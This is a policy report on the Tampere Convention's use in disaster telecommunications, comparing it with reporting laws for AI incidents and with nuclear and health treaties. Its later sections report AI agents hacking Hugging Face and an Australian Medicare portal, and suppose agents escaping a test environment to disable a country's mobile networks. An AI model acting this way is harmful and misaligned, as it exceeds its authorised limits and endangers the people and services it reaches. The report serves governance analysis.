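Members of the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster (ETC) can work without the cluster being formally activated. After hurricanes Irma and Maria in September 2017, WFP supported the Caribbean's regional disaster agency, and cluster members answered requests from individual islands. *ETC Situation Report #3* (2017) states that the cluster "has not been activated", but its members had already connected seven sites in Dominica.

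The ITU lends satellite phones and terminals, which it often gets from companies. In July 2017 it signed an agreement with UltiSat, a satellite services company, and two months later it had terminals to send to Dominica. Satellite operators also have a standing arrangement with UN relief bodies, the Crisis Connectivity Charter, to provide capacity in emergencies. The ITU and the cluster list the charter among their preparedness tools. Such an arrangement can settle in advance who will supply the bandwidth, but the ground equipment still has to enter the country.

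Télécoms Sans Frontières, a French charity, sends its own technicians with satellite kits and offers free calls to survivors and connections to relief teams. Luxembourg's government keeps portable satellite dishes ready and lends them through the cluster, while other governments pay for equipment or provide aircraft.

### What lets the equipment in

WFP and the ITU can rely on the UN agencies' usual exemption from import duty, so neither needs the Tampere Convention to avoid it. The exemption does not include a radio licence, so they still need the regulator's cooperation.

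Governments can arrange the entry of their equipment directly with the host country. In one unusual case, after the floods of May 2014, Serbia's embassy in Germany sent some relief items home as diplomatic mail to avoid customs delays, according to the IFRC's *The Impact of Regulatory Problems and the Gains from Legal Preparedness* (2015). The research group HERE-Geneva wrote the study for the IFRC and got the example from an interview with a relief worker.

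Charities and companies depend on the host country's ordinary customs and radio law, a special exemption or an agreement with a ministry. The Istanbul Convention on temporary imports can help, but the ITU describes it as covering personal effects and professional equipment "carried by visitors". That description fits a satellite phone carried by a visiting technician better than a pallet of terminals for local staff to unpack.

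### Tonga, a state party, in 2022

The Convention had bound Tonga for 17 years when an undersea volcano erupted near the country on 15 January 2022. The eruption cut the cable that linked Tonga to the outside world and the one between its islands. The first links abroad returned five days later (Rising, 2022, *Communication restored in Tonga 5 days after volcanic eruption*, Associated Press).

To keep out COVID-19, Tonga's government accepted equipment but no foreign technicians, so Tongan staff were to set it up with advice from abroad. The government also held every shipment in a warehouse for three days.

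The cluster arranged most of this help in phone calls. By 24 January it had spoken to the communications director of Tonga's National Emergency Management Office, who confirmed that satellite communications were the immediate need. On a call that day, relief agencies, governments and satellite companies compared what each could send and how to get it there, according to the minutes, the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *Global ETC Teleconference #2* (2022).

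The next table follows five shipments, counting days from the eruption.

| Equipment | Supplier | In Tonga | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 satellite phones | WFP's office in Fiji | By 28 January (day 13) | 31 January (day 16) |
| 3 portable satellite terminals | The cluster, with data from Télécoms Sans Frontières | By 31 January (day 16) | Two went to the Vava'u islands on 10 February (day 26) |
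| 1 satellite dish | University of the South Pacific | By 31 January or on 6 February | Still waiting on 23 February (day 39) |
| 6 satellite phones | ITU | Due on 16 February (day 32) | Due for release by 24 February (day 40) |
| 2 satellite dishes | Luxembourg | By 9 March (day 53) | 12 and 20 August (days 209 and 217) |

WFP's phones were in the warehouse for about three days. Staff expected to release them on 30 January, according to the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *Global ETC Teleconference #3* (2022), and the Prime Minister, his deputy and the emergency committee received them on 31 January.

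The university's dish took longer. The cluster's *ETC Situation Report #3* (2022) records it in quarantine by 31 January, but *ETC Situation Report #5* (2022) dates its time in the warehouse from 6 February and attributes this to a delay related to COVID-19. The dish had left the warehouse by 16 February, but a lockdown then delayed its installation. By 23 February a repair ship had fixed the international cable, and the cluster was asking whether anyone still needed the dish.

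Much of the delay came before the equipment reached Tonga. The ITU had promised its six phones by 24 January, but it waited in Geneva for three SIM cards to send with them, and the courier was late. The phones were due in Tonga on 16 February. According to the cluster's *ETC Situation Report #6* (2022), they were in quarantine the following week and expected out by 24 February, two days after service on the main island had largely returned. They were still useful because five of the six went to outer islands where the domestic cable remained broken.

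Luxembourg's satellite dishes reached Tonga in early March, but the need for a site survey and extra modems then held them up for five months, a delay that no customs treaty could have shortened.

The Convention was more relevant to another complaint, about import levies. From February 2022 onwards, the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's reports list "issues with import levies" among the causes of late shipments, up to and including its final account, *ETC Situation Report #18* (2023). The treaty was supposed to deal with this problem, since Article 5 provides for an exemption from duties on accepted assistance, as far as national law permits. But the reports give no amounts and do not identify the goods or the country that charged the levy, so it is unclear how much of the equipment was affected.

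The quarantine is a weaker example, because it was a health rule that applied to all relief goods, and the treaty leaves national law in place. Tonga also could not invoke the transit duty for equipment that changed planes in Brisbane or Auckland, because neither Australia nor New Zealand has joined the treaty. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, sent two satellite phones from Paris. They were going through customs in Auckland in mid-February and reached Tonga on 21 February.

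Some help bypassed the cluster at first. On 21 January Elon Musk asked on Twitter whether Tongans wanted terminals from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and Tongans living abroad replied that they did. The Prime Minister, quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Musk's Starlink connects remote Tonga villages still cut off after tsunami*, said Tonga was given 50 terminals and free capacity during the emergency. In February the communications ministry told the cluster that the terminals were being deployed, and the cluster then asked where. Kacific, another satellite company, was among the first to provide a back-up network even though it had been in a dispute with Tonga, according to NUPI, the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs.

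### Dominica and the boat from Guadeloupe

Dominica had also been a party since 2005 when Hurricane Maria struck in 2017. Télécoms Sans Frontières' *Hurricane Maria Dominica Interim Report* (2017) dates the storm's arrival to 19 September. The airports were closed and commercial ships could not sail, so the charity found a boat owner in Guadeloupe who was taking supplies across. Its first technician arrived on 21 September, and the next day relief teams had an internet connection at the stadium in Roseau, the capital.

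Two more satellite kits arrived on 23 September, and further equipment followed the next day. By 28 September, more than 600 responders had registered to use the connections that cluster members had set up at sites including the government's emergency centre, two airports and a hospital. This operation and the one in Sint Maarten eventually served more than 2,900 users from 50 humanitarian organisations and local communities, according to the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *Final ETC Situation Report #7* (2018).

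Neither the charity's report nor the cluster's September report mentions a problem at customs. Officials may have been flexible, or there may have been hardly a working customs post to pass through. The case is a poor test of import law because the technician arrived by private boat two days after the hurricane.

Dominica's director of telecommunications led a working group that asked aid agencies and charities to place satellite phones in strategic locations so that community leaders could report to the capital. Télécoms Sans Frontières lent five phones to police stations. Dominica is a party to the Convention, which covers this kind of help and lets a state ask a charity for it directly. As the charity describes it, though, this was an ordinary request at a coordination meeting, with no reference to the Convention.

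### Nepal, which had signed but not ratified

Nepal had no obligations under the treaty's operative articles when an earthquake struck it on 25 April 2015. Its government asked for international help the next day, and the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster activated its operation on 27 April. Nepal's Ministry of Information and Communications led the operation jointly with WFP.

Ten days after the earthquake, the cluster was providing shared internet at five sites, according to *Enabling critical connectivity in Nepal* by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. By September it had served 24 sites, and more than 1,550 people from over 250 organisations had registered (Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, 2015). The operation closed in October.

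Preparation explains part of this speed. Equipment brought in before an emergency does not have to clear customs during it, and a relief worker quoted in the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *Namaskaar Nepal* recalled that some equipment was already in the country. The worker also recalled that many of the people involved knew each other from a local working group.

No clearance time has been found for Nepal, so these dates cannot be compared directly with Tonga's and do not show that Nepal's customs officers were faster. They do show that an operation could get running quickly in a state outside the treaty with its government's support.

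### Did membership make a difference at the border?

A few other disasters provide further evidence, although the evidence about customs procedures is uneven. The 2015 study for the IFRC describes its material as anecdotal, and many of its interviewees were recalling events from years before.

| Disaster | Treaty status | What happened to equipment or relief goods |
|---|---|---|
| Sichuan earthquake, 2008 | China had not signed | Customs fast-tracked 28 batches of supplies, including satellite phones |
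| Pakistan floods, 2010 | Party since 2009 | Customs delayed satellite terminals by at least two weeks |
| Typhoon Haiyan, 2013 | The Philippines had not signed | Joint clearance desks at two airports eased the entry of relief goods |
| Niger food crisis, 2012–13 | Signed only | Humanitarian imports took three to four weeks |
| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | Dominica had been a party since 2005 | No customs delay on record |
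| Tonga eruption, 2022 | Party since 2005 | Three-day quarantine, longer for one dish, and trouble with levies |

Pakistan is the most awkward case for the treaty's supporters. It had been bound by the Convention for more than a year when the floods came, yet relief organisations had serious difficulties getting radio frequencies and clearing communications equipment. There were similar problems after the 2005 earthquake, before Pakistan joined. China had no treaty obligation but let satellite phones in quickly, although the figures for Sichuan come from Chinese state media.

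Six cases cannot isolate the effect of membership. The figures for Niger and the Philippines concern relief goods in general, and a food crisis that builds up over months puts less pressure on customs than an earthquake does. Still, the cases suggest that a government's own procedures, and its willingness to use them, mattered more at the border than whether it had joined the convention. In the Philippines, for example, staff from several ministries sat in one place at the airport, so an aid agency did not have to take its papers from office to office.

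### Has any state invoked the Convention?

A state formally invokes the Convention when it expressly relies on it in a request, offer or legal claim. The search for this report found no documented Article 4 requests since 2005. It covered only a small part of the possible evidence, mainly reports by the cluster and charities on particular disasters, so states may still have made such requests.

The lack of any mention of the Convention in such reports is only weak evidence that it wasn't used. The cluster writes them for relief workers who need to know which hospital has a connection and when the next flight leaves, so it could easily leave out a reference to a treaty. Its final report on Tonga covers the response from the first satellite phones to drone training and doesn't name the Convention, but a diplomat might still have cited it in a letter to Canberra or Luxembourg.

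The lack of examples in the promotional material is harder to explain, because people trying to persuade a government to join would normally mention a success if they knew of one. When the ITU and the cluster presented the treaty to governments in July 2022, they described its benefits and how to ratify it, but gave no example of a state that had used it. ITU's *How to become a party or be bound by the Tampere Convention* (2025), a set of slides for Rwanda, covers accession in detail and includes a model letter for the foreign minister to sign, but it gives no example either.

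Someone can also mention the treaty to get equipment released without a formal request from one state to another. The quarter of relief organisations that told the IFRC in 2006 that they had "used" the Convention may have done this. It could work, since a customs officer who is unsure of the rules may release equipment when shown an official-looking document. Without names or dates, nobody can count these cases.

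OCHA should have heard of every request, so a search of its correspondence could settle much of this. The search would show whether some requests have been forgotten or none were made in twenty years, though it would miss any that states made directly and failed to report.

### Why states would bother, and why they apparently don't

The simplest explanation for the lack of requests is that governments can already ask for help through other channels. In Tonga the partners held a conference call every few days. The call on 28 January 2022 included the ITU, several UN agencies, Luxembourg's government, the French and Japanese embassies, the US aid agency, satellite companies and Tonga's ambassador to the United Arab Emirates. An Article 4 request would have reached fewer of the organisations that had equipment to give, because the coordinator only has to forward it to states parties.

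The cluster was thus doing much of the work that the Convention gives to the ERC, by finding out what Tonga needed, telling possible suppliers and tracking what was on its way. Neither January attendance list names anyone from OCHA, though each includes several people with no organisation given. The UN's central emergency fund, which the ERC manages, did confirm $250,000 for the operation on 15 February.

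This explains the missing requests well, but not the delays. The cluster can find a satellite terminal for Pakistan, but it cannot order Pakistani customs to release the terminal. If the treaty worked at the border as its drafters hoped, relief agencies would have a reason to invoke it even with the cluster in place.

The treaty is also limited because too few assisting and receiving countries are both parties to it. Of the governments that helped Tonga with communications equipment, transport or money, only Luxembourg was bound by the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The United States had only signed it. Australia, whose air force flew in equipment, and Japan, which gave $217,000, had neither signed nor joined. The Logistics Cluster says that many of the countries where relief organisations work have shown no intention of joining.

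Yet Tonga and Luxembourg could have used the procedure and apparently did not. Tonga's communications ministry and disaster office instead signed a letter of agreement covering Luxembourg's dishes. The cluster's final report does not give the date of signing or specify whether the letter refers to the Convention. The treaty permits such agreements between parties. Luxembourg also got its equipment back, as the treaty requires, and the dishes left Vava'u for home in April 2023. Both sides may find a two-page letter about particular equipment more useful than a general treaty.

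The 2022 slides by the ITU and the cluster describe a "disconnect" within member states between the officials who ratified the treaty and customs staff, who often do not know about it and do not feel able to apply it. The slides also list the lack of national legislation and of an activation process as problems.

These problems probably explain the trouble at customs better than they explain the lack of requests. A foreign minister can send an Article 4 request without an implementing law, but has little reason to do so if the request does not change what happens at the airport.

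By "activation process", the slides seem to mean a domestic procedure for deciding when to use the treaty and who does what, since the Convention's duties apply to a party all the time. For instance, a country could name the official who signs the request, draft the text in advance, and have a standing order for customs and the radio regulator to apply their emergency rules as soon as the request goes out. Without such a procedure, a telecommunications official would have to work one out during the first days of the disaster, and would be more likely to call WFP instead.

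The ITU's 16 slides for Rwanda emphasize joining the convention. They explain how to approve, sign and deposit an instrument of accession and how to attach a reservation, but not how to ask for help once the country is a party.

A **shortage of staff at OCHA** is the least convincing of the usual explanations for the missing requests. Forwarding an email to fifty governments takes little time, and there is no known case of a request that reached OCHA and went no further. A small or overstretched team would probably first neglect the more time-consuming work of keeping contact lists current, drafting model agreements and reminding governments that the procedure exists. OCHA's staff cuts of 2025 may make that worse, but they came too late to explain the previous two decades.

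The evidence favours the first explanation for the absence of formal requests, and it suggests that weak national implementation caused the delays at customs. The treaty's small membership makes both problems worse. If all 193 UN members had joined, Tonga's disaster office would probably still have called the cluster, but Australia and New Zealand would at least have been obliged to help Tonga with transit.

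### Could the treaty be working quietly?

Supporters can reply that the number of requests is a poor measure of the Convention's effect. Article 9 calls for states to change their rules before a disaster, so a country that did this well would let equipment in without anyone mentioning the Convention. On this view, Dominica's trouble-free entry would count as a success.

Some evidence supports this view. Sweden changed its immunity law because of the treaty. The ITU also helps governments write national emergency telecommunications plans, which can address the same issues as Article 9. It held a workshop on such a plan for Tonga in March 2023. The ITU and the cluster report that UN agencies and the GSMA, working on the Secretary-General's roadmap for digital cooperation, devoted one of six proposed actions on connectivity in emergencies to the Convention.

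But Tonga's workshop took place 18 years after the treaty became binding on the country, and more than a year after the January 2022 eruption. If the Convention had been having an effect there without being formally invoked, a plan should have existed when the volcano erupted. The cluster's efforts have also been slow to show results. In April 2015, it planned to promote the treaty and work with governments on mapping their customs and licensing rules (Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, 2015). Seven years later, its slides still listed missing laws and unaware customs officers.

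The best-documented change in national law came from the IFRC's separate guidelines on foreign disaster relief, often called the IDRL Guidelines. The states party to the Geneva Conventions adopted them in 2007. The IFRC (2022) describes them as non-binding recommendations that help governments prepare their laws for common problems, including visas, customs clearance and taxes. According to the IFRC's study, 18 countries had adopted laws or procedures that drew on the guidelines by early 2015, and another 15 had drafts pending. The IFRC, OCHA and the Inter-Parliamentary Union also produced a model act for legislatures to adapt.

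The Philippines and Namibia have both eased the entry of relief goods without joining the Tampere Convention. Under the rules for the Philippines' 2010 disaster act, international disaster response law and related guidelines should also guide the import of foreign humanitarian aid. When Typhoon Haiyan struck in 2013, the government set up joint clearance desks, and most observers thought the response was quick and efficient. In Namibia, the Prime Minister's office informally exempted relief shipments from the usual stamps from different ministries during the 2009 floods. A 2012 law then required the Prime Minister to simplify customs procedures in disasters.

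The treaty may still have had an indirect influence, because the guidelines drew on existing international rules, including the Convention, but this is difficult to measure. The guidelines also had practical advantages over it. They cover tents, medicines and rescue dogs as well as radios, so one law can deal with all incoming relief, and a government can adopt them without ratifying anything. They are no more binding than the appeals of the 1970s, which achieved little. They seem to have achieved more because the IFRC followed them up with country-by-country legal advice, in more than 50 countries by 2015, and with a text that ministries could copy.

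To show that the Convention works without attracting notice, its supporters would need to find customs instructions or licensing rules that cite it, and shipments that officials released under those rules. Sweden's statute meets the first requirement, but Sweden seldom needs foreign satellite terminals. No similar law is known in Pakistan or Tonga, which have needed them.

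## How governments learned of AI incidents in 2026

A government that requests help under the Tampere Convention already knows its networks are down, but a government affected by an AI incident may not know that anything has happened. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or acts outside its authorised limits. Two cases from the summer of 2026 give some idea of what an emergency channel for such incidents would have to carry. In both, the American company OpenAI was running agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision.

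### Who knew first

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| First to know | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, in August |
| Who needed to be told | OpenAI, whose agents were responsible | The Australian government |
| Route | Public disclosure on 16 July | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| Time from the start of the incident to that message | 5 days | 84 days |

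Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after the disclosure, on 20 July. The dates do not prove that the disclosure prompted OpenAI's search, but a public notice can reach the responsible company even when the victim doesn't know whose agents attacked it.

In the Australian case, an agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists an Australian government data portal among the sites that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked. The victim could not issue a public notice until it knew about the incident, and OpenAI had that information.

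OpenAI's delay in reporting accounts for only part of the 84 days. If the company learned of the incident on 1 August, it took 44 days to find out and another 40 to tell the government. If it learned on 31 August, it took 74 days to find out and 10 to tell the government. Either way, more than half the delay came before the company knew. If a rule had required OpenAI to report within three days of discovery, the warning would have come 7 to 37 days earlier, but Australia would still have waited at least 47 days.

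A reporting deadline therefore cannot replace monitoring by the developer. A report would also need different contents from a Tampere request. On 18 June, Australia needed information rather than borrowed equipment: which files the agent had opened and when, whether it was still running, and whom to phone at OpenAI. Hugging Face needed much the same information, but first had to find out whose agents were involved.

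Governments may also need to reassure each other. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack, according to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by the Straits Times. If the Hugging Face incident had hit a Chinese target, the danger would have been greatest in the four days between the disclosure and OpenAI's identification of the source, because the American government could not yet have explained the attack.

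### Reporting laws in Europe, California and New York

Existing laws mostly require a developer to report to its regulator. Their deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or establishes what happened, so they would not have shortened the first part of the Australian delay.

The EU's AI Act (2024) has two sets of rules. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where the incident happened. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This route is hardly operating yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and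 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 55 is more relevant to companies like OpenAI because it covers the most capable general-purpose models. It requires their developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for these reports, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

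California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will require reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services from 1 January 2027, the effective date given in the title of a legal briefing published by Mondaq in April 2026.

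| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time limit | Is another country told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The authority tells the Commission, through an alert system that also reaches other member states |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developer | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No duty to tell countries outside the EU |
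| California | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | No duty |
| New York, from 2027 | Large developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty |
| US-China channel | Either government | The other government | None published | Yes, if a government chooses to use it |

None of the three laws would clearly have made OpenAI tell Australia. Article 73 requires reports to the member state where an incident happens, and Article 55 would at most have required a report to the AI Office. New York's law was not yet in force.

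California's definition is also narrow. It covers stolen or altered models and loss of control, but only where these cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act limits to events such as more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Opening files on a health insurance portal would not normally qualify. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the agent did that, OpenAI would have had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovery. California may pass such reports to the federal government, but the act does not require anyone to pass them to the Australian government.

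The deadlines seem reasonable. Under the fifteen-day standard, OpenAI's message of 10 September would have been on time if the company had learned of the incident on or after 26 August. Under a 72-hour limit, it would have been late if the company had learned of the incident at any time in August. The larger gap is in who receives the reports, because a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento may receive a prompt and accurate report about a foreign hospital or ministry and have no duty to forward it.

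### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the US and Chinese governments had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

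Neither quoted passage defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by the Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the channel would ensure that either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

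Bessent described something each government would be able to do, which is weaker than a notification duty, an obligation to tell others about an incident. A government embarrassed by agents from one of its own country's companies could stay silent without violating anything the two sides have published. It might still call, because silence would be risky if the other side had already found the intruder and suspected an attack.

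The channel could also overlap with others. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed at the same time to speed up work on military crisis communications. If an AI agent entered a military network, officials would need to know which line to use, and deciding this during the incident would delay their response.

So far the talks have taken place through trade channels. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

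This arrangement gives the dialogue senior sponsors but exposes it to disputes over chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the US brought technical experts to an earlier official meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024, to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie concludes that the meeting failed to make meaningful progress. A warning line could avoid this problem if technical staff ran it separately from the trade talks, but neither government has said it will set one up that way.

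### Did the November exchange take place?

The White House promised the next exchange by November, and the State Council promised it in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report of his remarks, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

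The presidents' conversation was apparently not the promised exchange, because five days later a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due in November. The Taiwanese report gives the date as November 27 and says both sides had confirmed it, but names no official who did.

The two delegations may have met that day, but no account of a meeting or announcement of a postponement has come to light. There is also no evidence that the channel is working or that either government has used it. A published account of the exchange, or a named office at each end of the channel, would change this assessment.

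Even a working line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. The agent's developer was American and the portal was Australian, so the warning had to pass between two friendly countries, and the arrangement does not cover communication between them.

### Treaties and proposals

No known treaty obliges a state to notify other states of an AI incident as such. The notification duties in treaties on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks could apply if an AI system caused one of those events, but they would not cover an agent reading health insurance files. The EU comes closest with Article 73, which requires national authorities to inform the Commission, but that duty applies only within the EU.

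Under the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), parties are to exchange relevant information "as appropriate" about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the convention sets no deadline for reporting an incident. Since 2024, the UN has run a voluntary directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. Such a directory could help an American official find the right person in the Australian government, but only if OpenAI had already told the American official about the incident.

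Proposals for something stronger have mostly been brief. In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement from Venice that called for national AI safety authorities to work together on incident reporting and contingency plans. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which offers 29 criteria for describing an incident. Shared criteria would help an official in one country understand a report from another, but the framework does not oblige anyone to send reports.

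In an article published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November 2026, LaRoche supports a hotline between the United States and China as "a step in the right direction". Starting with the two strongest AI countries makes sense given his concern about accidents that look like attacks.

When a reporter asked whether China's dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He did not propose an incident treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by the Straits Times, considered any arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A duty to report incidents would be much less demanding for governments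 than limits on their AI systems, so they might accept one even if his forecast is right.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, has suggested treating AI more like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. He was arguing against calls to slow AI development at a forum in Hong Kong, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber (*Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). As reported, he did not specify that states should notify each other of incidents.

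Aviation has such a rule between states. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes must notify the countries where it was registered, designed and built, among others. This works because a crash is hard to miss. For an incident like the one at the Medicare portal, the developer's country would instead have to notify the country where the agent had been.

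## What the Tampere record suggests for an AI emergency treaty

The Tampere Convention could already apply to a disaster caused by an AI system, because its definition of a disaster covers those caused by accidents or human activity. It would help the affected government obtain communications equipment, but it would not oblige anyone to warn that government, explain the fault or switch off the AI system.

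### An AI system takes down a country's networks

Suppose a company in Country D runs AI agents to test its own software. Some of them escape the test environment, enter the control systems of Country E's two mobile operators, and overwrite the settings of thousands of base stations. For two days, most people there cannot call an ambulance. Both countries are parties to the Convention.

The network failure fits the definition in Article 1 because it seriously disrupts society and poses a widespread threat to life. The definition would apply even though the agents are not human, because a company built and ran them, and anything the company did not intend would count as an accident. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would not have qualified, because reading files caused no disruption.

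| What Country E needs | What the Convention provides |
|---|---|
| Satellite terminals and technicians | It may ask any party, which must reply but may refuse |
| Early warning of the intrusion | Nobody has a duty to give it |
| An explanation of the fault | It may ask, and Country D may refuse |
| An end to the agents' activity | No power over the company or Country D |
| Compensation for the damage | No rule |

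The Tampere Convention counts "information" among telecommunication resources, so Country E could seek the explanation by asking Country D for a list of the settings that the agents changed. If Country D were the United States, which has signed but not ratified the treaty, it would not even have to reply.

The company might volunteer its engineers. Any immunity the engineers received would cover their assistance, but not the company's earlier mistakes. Country E could not use the treaty's dispute procedure against the company. A dispute about the original damage would also fall outside the treaty, which has no rules on running AI systems safely.

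Borrowed terminals would keep hospitals in contact. But until someone stopped the agents, the repaired base stations could fail again.

### Two nuclear treaties and the health regulations

Governments have also promised in other treaties to warn each other of emergencies. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not alert its neighbours, and a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September that year, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties in Vienna, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (full text in "The World and Japan" Database) and the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (text from the Centre for International Law in Singapore).

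The International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote in 2005, cover disease outbreaks and other health emergencies that may cross borders. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible emergency of international concern.

| | Tampere Convention | Nuclear notification | Nuclear assistance | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
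| Parties | 50 states | 132 states and 4 organisations | 127 states and 4 organisations | 196 states (2024) |
| Adoption to entry into force | 6½ years | 1 month | 5 months | 2 years |
| Deadline for notice | No duty | "Forthwith" | No duty | 24 hours after assessment |
| Recorded use | No documented request | Only mixed counts of events | Brazil's request in 1987 | First declared emergency in April 2009 |
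| Known failure to notify | Not applicable | No state owned up to a release in 2017 | Not applicable | WHO first saw news of COVID-19 on a city's website |

The nuclear assistance convention has almost the same request procedure as Tampere, with the IAEA as coordinator, so the Tampere drafters probably used it as a model.

However, the nuclear text is firmer in several places. Parties must, as far as they are able, tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could send, but Tampere left this optional. Their contact points must be available at all hours. The immunities do not depend on national law, although a state may opt out of the main ones when it joins. Tampere has no article on claims against helpers. The nuclear text requires the host state to handle these claims and to compensate helpers for injuries, unless a state has opted out or the person responsible acted with wilful misconduct.

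Brazil used the assistance convention seven months after it took effect. In September 1987 scrap collectors in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source, and on the 28th a doctor recognised the symptoms of radiation exposure. Brazil informed the IAEA and requested help under the convention, and the agency arranged for American medical experts to assist. A later IAEA report calls the accident the first test of the agency's role in coordinating help under the convention.

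Notifications are harder to count. A chart in the IAEA's *Annual Report 2019* shows between 105 and 313 recorded events a year from 2005 to 2019. The agency learned of some of them from earthquake alerts or news reports, and the chart does not separate out the accidents that states were obliged to report. Fewer than 20 events a year led to an assistance mission.

### Would the leading AI states join?

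Tampere's membership suggests that a stand-alone treaty on AI emergencies might leave out the states that matter most. The United States has not ratified Tampere, and China has not signed it. Many of the companies that build the most capable models are in these countries. If both stayed out of an AI treaty, one with fifty other members would bind few of the governments best placed to pass on a developer's warning.

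The two nuclear accident treaties are a counterexample. They are also standalone treaties, but the United States, China and Russia belong to both. Germany, Japan, Brazil and Italy also belong to both, though none of these four is a party to Tampere. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists the members on two web pages, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* and *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. According to the first, 31 of the parties to the notification treaty have a nuclear power plant in operation.

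So Tampere's being a separate treaty does not explain the gaps in its membership. In 1986 governments had just seen radiation from one country spread across much of Europe. They negotiated through the IAEA, which they already belonged to and which had been working on guidelines for mutual assistance. Four Nordic countries had signed a similar agreement with the IAEA in 1963. Tampere's supporters had no comparable shock to point to, and most governments could already get relief radios in other ways.

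The number of states a treaty needs for entry into force explains how quickly it took effect better than it explains its membership. The nuclear notification convention needed three states, while Tampere needed thirty. Drafters of an AI treaty could instead require particular states to join before it took effect, but this would give each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests must be ratified by 44 named states, including the United States and China, and is still not in force.

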